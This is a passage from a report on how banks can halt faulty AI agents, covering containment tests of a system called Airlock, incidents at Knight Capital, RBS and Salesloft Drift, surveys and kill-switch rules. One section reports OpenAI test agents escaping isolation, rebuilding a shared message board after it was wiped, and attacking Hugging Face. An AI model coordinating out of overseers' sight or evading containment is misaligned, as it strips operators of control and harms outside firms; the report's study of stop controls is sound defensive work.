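| None | Leave everything running | 13 | None |
| Block the faulty output | Delete the false entry from the vector store | 13 | None |
| Stop the faulty agent's whole team | Shut down every agent in the payments workflow | 0 | The assistant shut down |
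| Block all device commands | Block all payments, including the desk's | 0 | The automation agent could not act |
| Airlock's full quarantine | Pause every program that used the entry | 0 | The assistant stopped answering |
| Airlock's selective cut | Block only the affected agent's payments | 0 | About 33 replies relied on the false schedule |

Blocking the source after the late alert made no difference because the assistant already had the false entry in memory. Blocking it after the early alert worked best, preventing every wrong lamp command and keeping all 45 answers correct. Airlock kept only nine correct on average because its block usually arrived after the assistant's first read. A bank that catches a false entry before any agent has used it may only need to delete the entry.

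None of the controls produced a correct answer after the late alert. Airlock stops actions but doesn't repair an agent's memory, so the bank would still have to restore its vector store and restart the affected tasks.

### Cancel commands in the same tests

Zhan and colleagues also compared Airlock with the stop commands of A2A and LangGraph on seven-agent workflows. They counted a run as clean if no faulty action took effect after the alert. They also measured how much of the unaffected work was preserved without a rerun.

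| Control | Clean runs | Unaffected work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the whole run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, selective cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

LangGraph's perfect score for cancelling a run is consistent with Khan's findings. Khan cancelled runs while a tool was in the middle of an action. In the workflows that Zhan and colleagues used, the agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable actions when the late alert came, so a cancellation could have missed few actions.

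Returning to a checkpoint can repeat actions already taken, which matters more at a bank than in a smart home. LangGraph reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 actions on outside systems. If those actions had been payments without idempotency keys, customers could have paid twice.

### Whether the stop arrives in time

A command to block an agent takes time to reach it. In the main runs, commands to the busiest of the three sites took up to 2,299 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, so about one command in a hundred took longer. The example agent takes three seconds to approve a payment, so a delay of 2.3 seconds would usually let through at most one more approval. A broker's agent sending 100 orders a second would send about 230 more. Neither figure includes what the agent does while staff notice the fault and decide to act.

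When Airlock chooses where to block a fault, it counts a command as useful only if this condition holds:

```
time now + planning allowance + control delay < earliest time of the action
time now +      0.05 s        +     0.4 s     < earliest time of the action
```

Airlock's default estimate of the delay is 0.4 seconds, so if a wrong payment could leave in 0.3 seconds, it would look for another place to block it. The slowest delays in the tests were more than five times as long as the estimate, so Airlock can't rely on it alone. It adds temporary holds where the estimate leaves too little time, and waits for each site to confirm its block before reporting that it has contained the fault. Like Zhu and Wang's protocol, it uses fences. When the researchers added a four-second delay, a version that ignored the timing condition let a faulty action through in 1 of 12 runs, while the full version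 let none through.

### What carries over from lamps to payments

The mechanism applies well to banks, whose agents also share memory. Bank operators face the same choice between a narrow stop that misses affected agents and a broad one that halts sound work.

These success rates don't carry over to a bank. A person can switch a lamp off again, but a bank can't recall a Faster Payment. The researchers also classed the assistant's replies as harmless, so the selective cut didn't block them. A bank's agent might give a customer the wrong account details, and the customer could then send money to that account. The bank would have to block such replies too, which would remove much of the selective cut's advantage.

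In most tests, the researchers told Airlock which output was faulty. A bank may at first know only of a symptom, such as a customer's complaint about a missing payment. In 36 further runs, Airlock received only a downstream symptom and had to look for the source. It ranked the symptom first and the true source second every time. The selective cut acted on the first choice, the symptom, and was clean in 9 of 12 runs. In the other three, the fault had also spread along branches that didn't pass through the symptom.

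Airlock also needs a record of every read and control over every outside action. The example bank would have to log each search of the vector store and route the consumer's payments through Airlock's checks. The guarantee doesn't cover agents that try to get around those checks.

The number of agents is another obstacle. In a stress test with 63 agents across 63 simulated sites, records reached Airlock's central program up to 91 seconds late, and only 1 of 22 runs was clean. Airlock didn't wrongly report any of these faults as contained. During a 91-second delay, the example agent would approve about 30 payments, worth £120,000. BNY already has more than 63 digital employees, although they don't necessarily work on one shared task.

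### How long revoked credentials keep working

Neither Khan nor Zhan and colleagues measured how long a cloud service keeps accepting a deleted key or a revoked token. The delays given earlier for Microsoft and AWS come from the suppliers themselves, and this report cites no independent measurement that confirms them.

The bank can measure the delay on its own systems. It creates a test credential that can only read a harmless record, and a program uses it once a second. Staff revoke the credential and time how long it takes for the system to refuse a request. They should repeat this for each gateway and site, and test open connections as well as new ones.

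Estimating the longest delay takes more than one trial when a gateway reuses the issuer's answers about whether a credential is valid. If the gateway keeps each answer for a minute and staff revoke the credential at a random moment, the delay can be anything from 0 to 60 seconds. A single trial has a 90% chance of showing a delay under 54 seconds, but the chance that 30 independent trials all do is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The longest delay in 30 trials is therefore a much safer figure for planning.

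## What incidents show about stopping automated systems

While a researcher testing a stop command knows in advance what is wrong and when to use it, staff at a real firm have to find the fault, choose an action and judge its side effects with the system still running. The incidents below show how that can go wrong. Two happened at financial firms in 2012, before AI agents existed. The others involved a large group of AI agents at OpenAI and stolen tokens for an AI chat tool. None involved an AI agent making payments for a bank, but the firms were trying to control the same things a bank would need to control: queues, shared accounts, tokens and programs that keep working after someone has tried to stop them.

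### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent unwanted orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the incident in detail.

The software was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. One of its eight servers was running old code that kept sending orders after a customer's order had been filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

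Knight had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. That account also collected positions from other sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The bank in the earlier example, whose consumer and payments desk use the same service account, would have a similar problem. Knight's monitoring tool made the search harder because it sent no alerts, did not display the limits that staff were supposed to enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

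The account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own. An automatic limit would have reacted almost at once:

```
final positions      = $3.5 billion + $3.15 billion  = $6.65 billion
average growth       = $6.65 billion / 2,700 seconds = about $2.5 million a second
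time to reach limit  = $2 million / $2.5 million     = about 0.8 seconds
```

This estimate assumes that the positions grew steadily and that all of them passed through the account, so the real figure could be several seconds. A limit that low might also have halted trading on normal days, since the account held other positions too. But Knight knew how to build such a control, since some strategies in one of its trading groups shut down automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

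Disconnecting the router would also have interrupted legitimate orders, since it usually handled about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares. Knight was losing an average of about $10 million a minute, so the interruption would have been worth it. But Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and its technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

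Staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and one attempt made the fault worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which left the old code to handle orders there. The affected orders carried a marker that the new code used to select a new trading programme, but the same marker triggered the faulty function in the old code. Customers' orders kept arriving with the marker, and the seven servers began to make the same error as the eighth.

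Operators of the payments agent could make a similar mistake if they restored an earlier version of the agent while the intake queue was still supplying tasks prepared for the newer one. Freezing the queue before changing the software would prevent this and give staff time to find the fault. If nobody stopped the agent, it would approve 900 payments worth £3.6 million in 45 minutes.

Knight still held $6.65 billion of unwanted positions after it stopped the router, and it lost its money on those positions. A broker therefore needs a plan for closing positions as well as a way to stop new orders. For a bank, the equivalent of closing positions is trying to recover payments that have passed the commit point.

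The order is a settlement in which Knight agreed to pay $12 million and neither admitted nor denied the findings, apart from the regulator's jurisdiction (SEC, 2013). It does not identify which action ended the faulty trading. The order is good evidence that Knight lacked a prepared way to stop the trading, but it does not show how quickly one would have worked.

### How an interrupted queue disrupted RBS for weeks

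Six weeks before Knight's loss, staff at the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) group also made a problem worse by undoing a software change. Three of the group's banks, RBS, NatWest and Ulster Bank, updated customers' accounts overnight with batch schedulers, which are programs that queue jobs such as recording deposits, withdrawals and payroll payments and run them in the right order. NatWest and Ulster Bank shared one scheduler, while RBS had its own.

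Staff upgraded the shared scheduler on Sunday, June 17, 2012, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2014). On Monday night the system slowed and some batches failed, but specialists reran them by hand and finished that night's work. On Tuesday staff removed the upgrade. The upgraded version was incompatible with the older one, and many jobs then failed to appear in the queues.

The removal therefore did far more damage than the fault that had prompted it. Staff had tested the removal, but only on a version of the upgrade that lacked a later patch, and without a realistic volume and mix of jobs in the queues. A bank could make the same mistake with an AI agent by testing a restart on an empty queue and then restarting with 1,500 payments waiting.

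Technical staff began reloading the missing jobs by hand. By Wednesday morning they had nearly finished NatWest's Tuesday batch, but not Ulster Bank's. By Thursday, Ulster Bank was more than a day behind, so one day's processing started before the previous day's had ended. Files and jobs from several days interfered with each other, which created further backlogs.

A queue can only catch up if it processes work faster than new work arrives. Suppose a bank is B days behind and can process k days' work in a day. It then needs this long to catch up:

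```
days to catch up = B / (k - 1)

one day behind, k = 1.25:  1 / 0.25 = 4 days
one day behind, k = 2:     1 / 1    = 1 day
one day behind, k = 1:     never
```

These illustrative values of k show why spare capacity matters after a freeze, though the formula leaves out the interference between batches that slowed Ulster Bank further. In March 2014 the group moved to four separate schedulers, and RBS (2014) reported that batches then ran twice as fast.

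The FCA's notice gives the number of days for which each system was not fully working:

| System | RBS | NatWest | Ulster Bank in Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash machines | 8 | 9 | 19 |
| Online banking | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Branch counters | Unaffected | 9 | 20 |
| Debit cards in shops | 8 | 9 | 19 |
| International trade and bonds | 29 | 29 | 29 |

RBS's own scheduler partly protected it, but its accounts depended on information from the other two banks, including payments from their customers. Separate queues limit the damage only to the extent that the work in them is independent. A bank would have the same problem if it gave each of its agents its own queue but let them all depend on one set of customer records.

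Many of these systems kept running throughout. Cash machines were generally available but showed old balances because transactions were missing or duplicated. Some customers could not withdraw money they had, and others risked overdrawing without knowing it. Freezing a payments queue could similarly affect other AI agents in the bank, because agents that read balances would keep making decisions from out-of-date figures. Operators who freeze a queue therefore need to notify the people and programs that rely on its results.

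The failure affected at least 6.5 million customers in the UK, about a tenth of the population. Some businesses could not pay their staff, and some customers abroad had no access to cash. People who banked elsewhere did not receive expected payments. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2014), which supervises the financial soundness of British banks, concluded that the failure could in an extreme case have harmed the stability of the financial system.

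The banks did have one useful fallback, a "stand-in" limit that let customers spend up to £200 on a debit card. They set it because card payments in shops were being checked against wrong balances. They accepted that some customers would spend money they did not have so that most people could buy food and fuel. A bank whose payments agent is off could make a similar choice by having its desk repair small or urgent payments first.

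The RBS group paid about £70.3 million in redress to UK customers and £460,000 to people and firms that were not its customers. The FCA fined the banks £42 million and the PRA fined them £14 million. RBS (2014) accepted the British regulators' findings and confirmed these fines, along with a €3.5 million fine that Ulster Bank's Irish business paid to the Central Bank of Ireland. The British fines and redress total almost £127 million, excluding the cost of repairs.

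The FCA blamed the banks for weak testing and risk controls but judged the technology department's response satisfactory, because it brought in extra staff and found new ways to speed up the work. Poor crisis management therefore does not explain the long recovery. In its continuity policy, the group had prepared for the total loss of a data centre but given too little attention to software failures, which are more likely.

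A proper freeze of the example bank's release queue should be much easier to reverse than the RBS interruption, provided that staff know which payments have already gone out. RBS's queues were interrupted unintentionally, some of the jobs disappeared from them, and the jobs had to run in sequence. The 90 payments on the example bank's queue are separate from one another, and the freeze would leave all of them in place.

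### Stolen tokens and a late revocation at Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, thieves used stolen OAuth tokens to take data from companies that used Drift, an AI website chat tool made by the US software company Salesloft. These companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they stored records about their own customers. Anyone who held the tokens for that connection could read the same data as Drift. The AI did not malfunction, but the case shows the uses and limits of revoking credentials.

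The thefts from Salesforce began as early as August 8 and continued until at least August 18, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a report by Google's security researchers (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). On August 20, two days after the last known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. This was the right action, but it came too late to prevent any of the known thefts from Salesforce. SC Media put the number of affected organisations at more than 700.

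Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published an unusually precise timeline of what happened to its own data:

| Date in 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 12, 22:14 | A thief logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system with a stolen credential |
| August 17, 11:11:56 | The thief starts exporting the text of customer-support cases |
| August 17, 11:15:18 | The export ends |
| August 20 | Salesloft revokes the connections between Drift and Salesforce |
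| August 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| August 25 | Cloudflare disables the Drift account and revokes its secrets |
| August 26–29 | Cloudflare continues to analyse the stolen text and replace exposed tokens |
| September 2 | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |

The export took 3 minutes and 22 seconds, so even a token that expired after five minutes could have remained valid throughout. An operator who noticed the export as it began would have had almost no time to investigate before revoking access. There was a better opportunity to stop the thief during the more than four days they spent exploring Cloudflare's records before taking them. Cloudflare now recommends alerts for large exports and for logins from unfamiliar places, and rules that accept connections only from known IP addresses.

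The stolen text also remained dangerous after Drift's tokens were revoked, because customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into support requests. Larsen and colleagues found that the thieves were searching the text for such credentials, including keys to Amazon's cloud. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data. It replaced them all and identified no suspicious use, but the thieves had the text for days before Cloudflare knew of the theft. Operators who shut down an agent after a leak should therefore list the credentials the agent could read as well as those it used to log in.

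The revocation of August 20 also missed some tokens. Drift had a separate connection to email, and on August 9 a thief had used the tokens for that connection to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google's researchers confirmed this only on August 28, and Google then revoked the tokens and disabled the connection. Salesloft had initially indicated that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Elastic, a software company, had received no notice that it was affected, but it investigated and found one exposed email account.

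This is a real example of the incomplete list that Zhu and Wang warn about in their theory. Salesloft's revocation may have worked for every token it covered, but it didn't cover the email connection, which was a separate route out.

Customers also had little idea how urgent the problem was. In its first alert, Salesloft asked them to re-authenticate Drift's connection to Salesforce, which would invalidate the existing tokens, but did not mention the token theft, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Cloudflare had no indication on August 20 that the revocation might concern its own data, and began its response three days later. A bank that learns a supplier has revoked its credentials should ask why at once, even if everything still appears to work.

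Operators should also secure or disconnect the system that stores the tokens before they issue new ones. The thieves had taken the tokens from Drift's own cloud environment, according to Salesloft's account in SecurityWeek. If they had still had access when customers re-authenticated, they might have taken the replacements too.

### When another company cuts the connection

Salesforce then blocked the Drift connection, according to an August 27 advisory in its *Security Advisories*. A day later it disabled every connection to Salesloft's products as a precaution. Customers who used Salesloft without Drift lost a working service because of a stop they had not ordered and could not reverse.

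The wider connection came back on September 7, ten days after Salesforce had disabled it, according to SecurityWeek. Drift, the product the thieves had used, was to stay disabled until further notice (Salesforce, 2025). This was a sensible order because the products with no known fault came back first.

After the connection was restored, customers still needed help reconciling their data before Salesloft could turn synchronisation back on, according to the company's incident page, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025). During a cut-off, staff can change a customer's record in one system without the change reaching the other, and someone then has to decide which version is right. Salesloft expected the work to be quick once it had contacted a customer. It marked the incident as resolved on October 29, two months after Salesforce had disabled all of Salesloft's connections.

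A bank that rents its AI model faces the same risk. The provider, or an intermediary, can disable the model endpoint for reasons unrelated to the bank. At full speed, the payments desk in the example could replace only 15% of the agent's output. That might be enough for an afternoon, but after ten days the bank would have a very large backlog. It would need more trained staff, a second model it had already tested, or a decision about which payments to leave unprocessed.

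A company in Salesforce's position has good reason to act broadly, because it cannot easily know which of Salesloft's other connections are safe, and further thefts would harm its own customers. But the stop mostly disrupted firms that had no part in the decision. A bank can prepare by asking its suppliers who can disable a service, how they will announce it and what the bank must do before the service resumes.

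### Agents that rebuilt what OpenAI had wiped

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had tried to stop an earlier part of the agents' behaviour, but the attempt failed because new agents took over from old ones. It is the best-known case of a stop failing for this reason.

The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but according to Zhan and colleagues, they used legitimate credentials for a shared software repository to set up a message board. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity, but its significance was not apparent at the time and the run continued. Later, halting the experiments and wiping the repository removed the running agents and their messages. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files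 on it, and about 700 then joined the attack.

Wiping the repository deleted what the agents had written but did not prevent the next agents from writing there, just as purging a queue does not stop a running producer from adding more tasks. If the new agents had the same goals, access and shared space, they did not need the old messages to arrive at the same idea. A bank's agent can likewise repeat a fault after a restart, even with an empty memory, if its instructions and permissions have not changed.

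A more effective stop would have removed the agents' ability to use the repository as a shared space. OpenAI could have given each agent its own storage, or allowed agents to read from the repository but not write to it. Either change might have interrupted work the agents were supposed to do, since they held the credentials legitimately. OpenAI could also have waited to start new agents until someone understood what the first ones had done. That would have delayed the experiments but carried little other risk, because no customers depended on them. A bank that halted all new agents would have to send the work to its staff.

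OpenAI also took nine days from the start of the attack to discover that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The attack took place on July 11–13 and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI did not link it to its agents until July 20. It then moved to contain them.

Hugging Face could protect its own systems during that time, but only OpenAI could shut down the agents. A bank could be on either side of such an incident. If its agent sent harmful requests to another firm, the bank might first learn of it from that firm. The bank would need a contact outsiders can reach at any hour, and records that let staff trace a complaint to a particular agent.

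In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release, Axios reported. Reinforcement learning is the part of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The pause covered far more than the agents involved in the attack, which shows how the response can grow when a first, narrow stop fails.

The case is limited evidence about banks. It involved a very large number of agents that OpenAI had assigned attack tasks, whereas a payments agent has a narrow job and few reasons to communicate with copies of itself. Zhan and colleagues also describe the incident to explain why their own containment system is needed. But their main point, that stopping the running programs and deleting their output does not change what the next programs will be able to do, does not depend on the agents' skill or numbers.

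### Stops that leave no public record

All these incidents became public because they did serious harm. A firm that stops a faulty system within seconds has no loss to explain, and regulators have little reason to publish an order about it. The published cases therefore cannot show how often stops fail. For example, four published failures could come from 10 attempts to stop a system, a failure rate of 40%, or from 10,000 attempts, a rate of 0.04%.

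Some successful stops appear in the documents about failures. RBS's specialists rescued the overnight batch on the Monday, and the FCA described this only because Tuesday's attempt went badly. Knight's automatic shutdown for some trading strategies appears in a footnote, with no record of how often it worked. Smaller failures can also stay hidden. In October 2011, Knight lost almost $7.5 million after a trading desk kept using test data by mistake. The SEC described that loss in its order about the much larger one, and criticised Knight for fixing only the system involved.

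Investigators also know the outcome. Knight's 97 emails look like an obvious warning to someone who has read about the 45 minutes that followed, but the staff who received them did not usually read automated messages of that kind. The SEC's order does not give the number of similar emails that arrived on days when nothing went wrong. Without that number, nobody can tell whether a rule to halt trading after such messages would have saved Knight or would often have halted trading unnecessarily.

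Much of the information also comes from companies describing their own failures. They have the best records, but they also need to reassure customers and consider lawsuits. Salesloft published the main steps of the theft, but CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that the company had not explained how the thieves got into its account on GitHub, a code storage service, or what they did in its systems.

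None of these accounts gives the time between the order to stop and the last harmful action, which is the figure an operator most needs. The 45 minutes at Knight include the time staff spent looking for the fault, and the accounts of Drift give the day of the revocation but not how long it took to take effect. A bank can collect this figure itself by recording both times whenever it stops a system, including during drills and false alarms. Those records would include successful stops that are never reported to a regulator.

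## What surveys, supervisors and rules say about firms' ability to stop AI systems

ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, asked more than 3,400 people in those fields how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Of the respondents, 56% did not know, 32% believed it would take no more than 60 minutes, and 7% expected it to take longer.

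ISACA's "within 60 minutes" covers both firms that could stop an agent in seconds and firms that would need the full hour. In that hour, the payments agent in the example would approve another 1,200 payments, worth £4.8 million.

The poll covered every industry, and many respondents work in audit or privacy and would never have to stop a system themselves. Their organisation may be able to stop one even if they don't know how long it takes. The answers about documented processes are harder to explain this way. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk* reports that only 20% said it had one. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*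 puts the share with a documented process that the organisation tests regularly at 12%.

ISACA found that 71% of organisations had never run an exercise for an AI incident, Mascellino reported in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (September 2026).

### What the 72% figure for banks measures

*72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026), an article in the trade newspaper American Banker, describes a survey that seems to show that banks are badly unprepared. Wolters Kluwer (2026) surveyed 230 US banking professionals at institutions ranging from community banks with under $1 billion in assets to those with more than $50 billion.

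The 72% adds two answers together. Some respondents said that their bank was least prepared to report an AI failure to regulators, and others said that it was least prepared to use a kill switch. The published percentages match these numbers of people:

```
least prepared for regulatory reporting:   87 / 230 = 37.83%
least prepared for kill switches:          79 / 230 = 34.35%
either one:                               166 / 230 = 72.17%
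```

So about a third of the respondents, not 72%, named kill switches, and they did not necessarily mean that their bank lacked one. The summary page for Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) describes the answers as areas of "weakest preparedness". A bank might name kill switches because the one it has works slowly. Another bank might have no kill switch but name reporting because it is even worse at that. The share of banks without a kill switch could therefore be higher or lower than 34%.

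Wolters Kluwer's press release made this less clear by describing the 34.35% as people who said kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". Crosman's headline then described both groups as banks that lack something. The respondents were individuals, and several may work for the same bank. If they were a random sample, the margin of error on the 34% would be about plus or minus six percentage points.

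Wolters Kluwer sells compliance software and services, so it benefits when banks feel unprepared. The answers may still be honest, but the company had a commercial reason to present them in the most alarming way.

### Two other surveys of financial firms

A larger survey covered kill switches more directly. FT Longitude, a research firm owned by the Financial Times, questioned 300 banking leaders in 31 countries for SAS and Microsoft. According to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), 42% of the banks lacked defined kill switches to deactivate AI models that cross preset boundaries. SAS sells risk and AI software to banks, so this survey has a commercial sponsor too. The result also doesn't show what the other banks have, since a "defined" switch could be a tested control or a paragraph in a policy.

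A switch that acts when a model crosses a boundary also needs a way to detect the crossing. Only 19% of the banks monitored their models in real time for drift, a gradual change in behaviour or accuracy. If the remaining 58% all had kill switches, at least 39% of the banks had a switch without that monitoring. These banks may have other alarms, such as payment limits or customer complaints, but those can take longer to reveal a slow fault.

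At 92% of the banks, someone had also developed or was running at least one large language model outside the bank's formal governance. A kill switch that covers only approved models would not stop these.

The central-bank survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank ran with the FCA and published on October 26. The Bank has no product to sell, but the results describe the firms that responded rather than the whole sector. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part and only 105 completed the full survey, on which most of the detailed findings rest.

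Among the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2%, which would be about two of the 105 firms, reported agents with broad autonomy, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to start payments, execute trades or approve outcomes for customers. The payments agent in the example, which approves its own corrections, would be unusual in Britain today.

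Many firms in the survey described their cloud providers as both highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested their exit plans, which set out how to leave a supplier.

### What supervisors are asking banks

US regulators began asking banks about these controls in 2026. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), an October 13 Reuters report published by Khaleej Times, describes written and spoken questions to banks of all sizes. The questions come from the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits. The regulators ask what limits banks put on AI agents, who approves the agents' actions, whether banks can trace the agents' decisions and how they can shut down autonomous systems.

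These regulators are still collecting information and have not told banks what to do. Reuters based its whole report on six unnamed people, and the three US regulators declined to comment. The report is reasonable evidence that regulators are asking about shutdowns, but it does not show what answers they would accept.

European supervisors put more weight on recovery. One of the unnamed people said supervisors had asked euro-zone banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI, and to make sure they can switch these systems off and restart them in a controlled way. The person also said some firms still had significant gaps. British supervisors are encouraging the largest banks to consider "bare metal" recovery, in which an entirely separate system takes over if attackers compromise the bank's main one. This is expensive to build, and the British authorities plan to work with banks on it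 rather than impose new requirements.

A separate recovery system, like the example bank's second site, could send payments that operators had just frozen, so a bank would have to copy every stop order to that system before starting it.

The FCA published its observations of good and poor AI practice on October 19. It expects firms to stress-test AI systems, keep fallback options and understand how much they rely on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). It also wants senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems.

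The FCA's plan to extend incident reporting to significant AI failures and near-misses may be its most useful step towards measuring how well firms can stop AI systems. A bank that halted a faulty agent before it did damage would then have a near-miss to report, and the FCA could begin to count successful stops as well as failed ones. Only 24% of financial authorities surveyed by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance collected data on the industry's use of AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years, according to The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*.

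### What US banks have changed since July 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and several US banks then set up internal teams to examine their own systems. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), published on November 23, lists changes at several large and mid-sized banks. The article also relies on unnamed sources and attributes some of the measures to only one of them. It names no banks and gives no results.

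Most of the measures limit what an agent can do before anyone needs to stop it. Banks are giving agents fewer credentials, restricting the systems they can reach, separating them from critical systems and keeping test environments apart from daily operations. They are also bringing agents into the programmes that manage staff logins. Of these measures, this one could help most in an emergency if it gives each agent its own identity.

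According to one source, banks are also limiting how long agents can keep working. A time limit stops a faulty agent even if nobody has noticed the fault. If the example bank let its agent run for 30 minutes at a time, an unnoticed fault could lead to at most 600 wrong approvals in one session, worth £2.4 million. The limit contains the loss only if a person or an independent check has to approve each new session, rather than the orchestrator starting it by itself. Checking the agent every half hour would mean 48 checks a day, and staff might soon approve new sessions without looking.

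The same source said that banks were making backup plans to keep operating if they had to shut an agent down. Such a plan needs to do more than name who takes over, because the example bank's payments desk is far too slow to replace the agent.

### A switch for the whole market

In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said the authorities were considering whether they need guardrails similar to circuit breakers, which pause trading after sharp price moves, or kill switches that could limit or stop trading across the market. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* reports the speech, which she gave at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal.

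She was concerned that AI agents at many firms might respond to the same event in the same way. Suppose 50 brokers have agents that each sell a small holding when prices fall by 3%. Each agent may be following its instructions and limits, so no broker has a reason to stop its own. But their combined sales could push prices down further and trigger more selling. Only an exchange or an authority could see the combined effect and halt the selling.

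A market-wide switch would be a poor substitute for a firm's own. It would halt trading for thousands of sound traders because of one faulty agent, and that agent could keep preparing orders during the pause and send them when trading resumed. It also wouldn't affect payments. However, if every firm stopped its own trading agents at the same moment, buyers could disappear and a fall in prices could get worse.

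Breeden presented this as a question still under study. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to learn which features of agents lead to herding. Breeden also doubted that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes, which makes it more important to be able to stop an agent quickly.

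### What four sets of rules require

Rules for automated trading have required stopping controls for years, while rules written for AI are newer and less specific.

The SEC's case against Knight Capital centred on the US market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers that send orders to exchanges and similar trading venues. Their systems must automatically reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, or that appear erroneous or duplicated, before those orders reach the market. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The rule does not require a separate emergency button.

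Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading to have a "kill functionality" that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they use. A firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. At all times, its compliance staff must either have access to the kill functionality or be able to reach someone who does.

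Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers a wider range of systems in less detail. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state (quoted in Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). The Act doesn't define a safe state or set a time limit. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, the National Law Review reported that month. The new date is December 2, 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes judging people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

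India's central bank published draft guidance for banks and other lenders on June 24 and asked for comments by July 24 (Reserve Bank of India, *RBI issues draft 'Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management'*, 2026). Under the draft, firms should have "override, suspension, or deactivation mechanisms, including kill-switch arrangements" (Reserve Bank of India, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*, 2026). They should also plan fallbacks, such as manual work or a substitute model, in case a model fails or becomes unavailable.

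| Rule | What a firm must be able to stop | Who acts | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Orders that break preset limits | The broker's automatic controls | Before the order reaches the market |
| EU algorithmic trading rule | All unexecuted orders | The investment firm | Immediately |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk AI system | The people who oversee it | No time given |
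| Indian draft guidance | An AI model | The bank or lender | No time given |

None of the four requires or recommends that a firm revoke an agent's credentials, freeze its task queues or lock its data stores, but some provisions come close. The US rule requires brokers to limit trading-system access to people and accounts they have approved in advance. The Indian draft recommends controls against unauthorised access to models and an inventory that shows which models depend on one another. The inventory would help operators predict what else a stop would disrupt, but it doesn't cover the queues between models.

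The example agent would fall outside all four. It makes payments rather than trades, its bank is British, and the AI Act does not list correcting payment instructions as a high-risk use. The bank would instead have to satisfy general British rules on resilience and accountability. The FCA has said it will make full use of these rules before seeking new powers over AI. US banks have a similar gap. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the April 17 version of the guidance they would normally follow leaves out the relevant kinds of AI.

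### Who may order a halt, and of what

A working switch is useless if nobody has authority to use it. Perez, a law professor, argues that a stop is an institutional practice as well as a device. His theory covers what someone can interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts in the decision.

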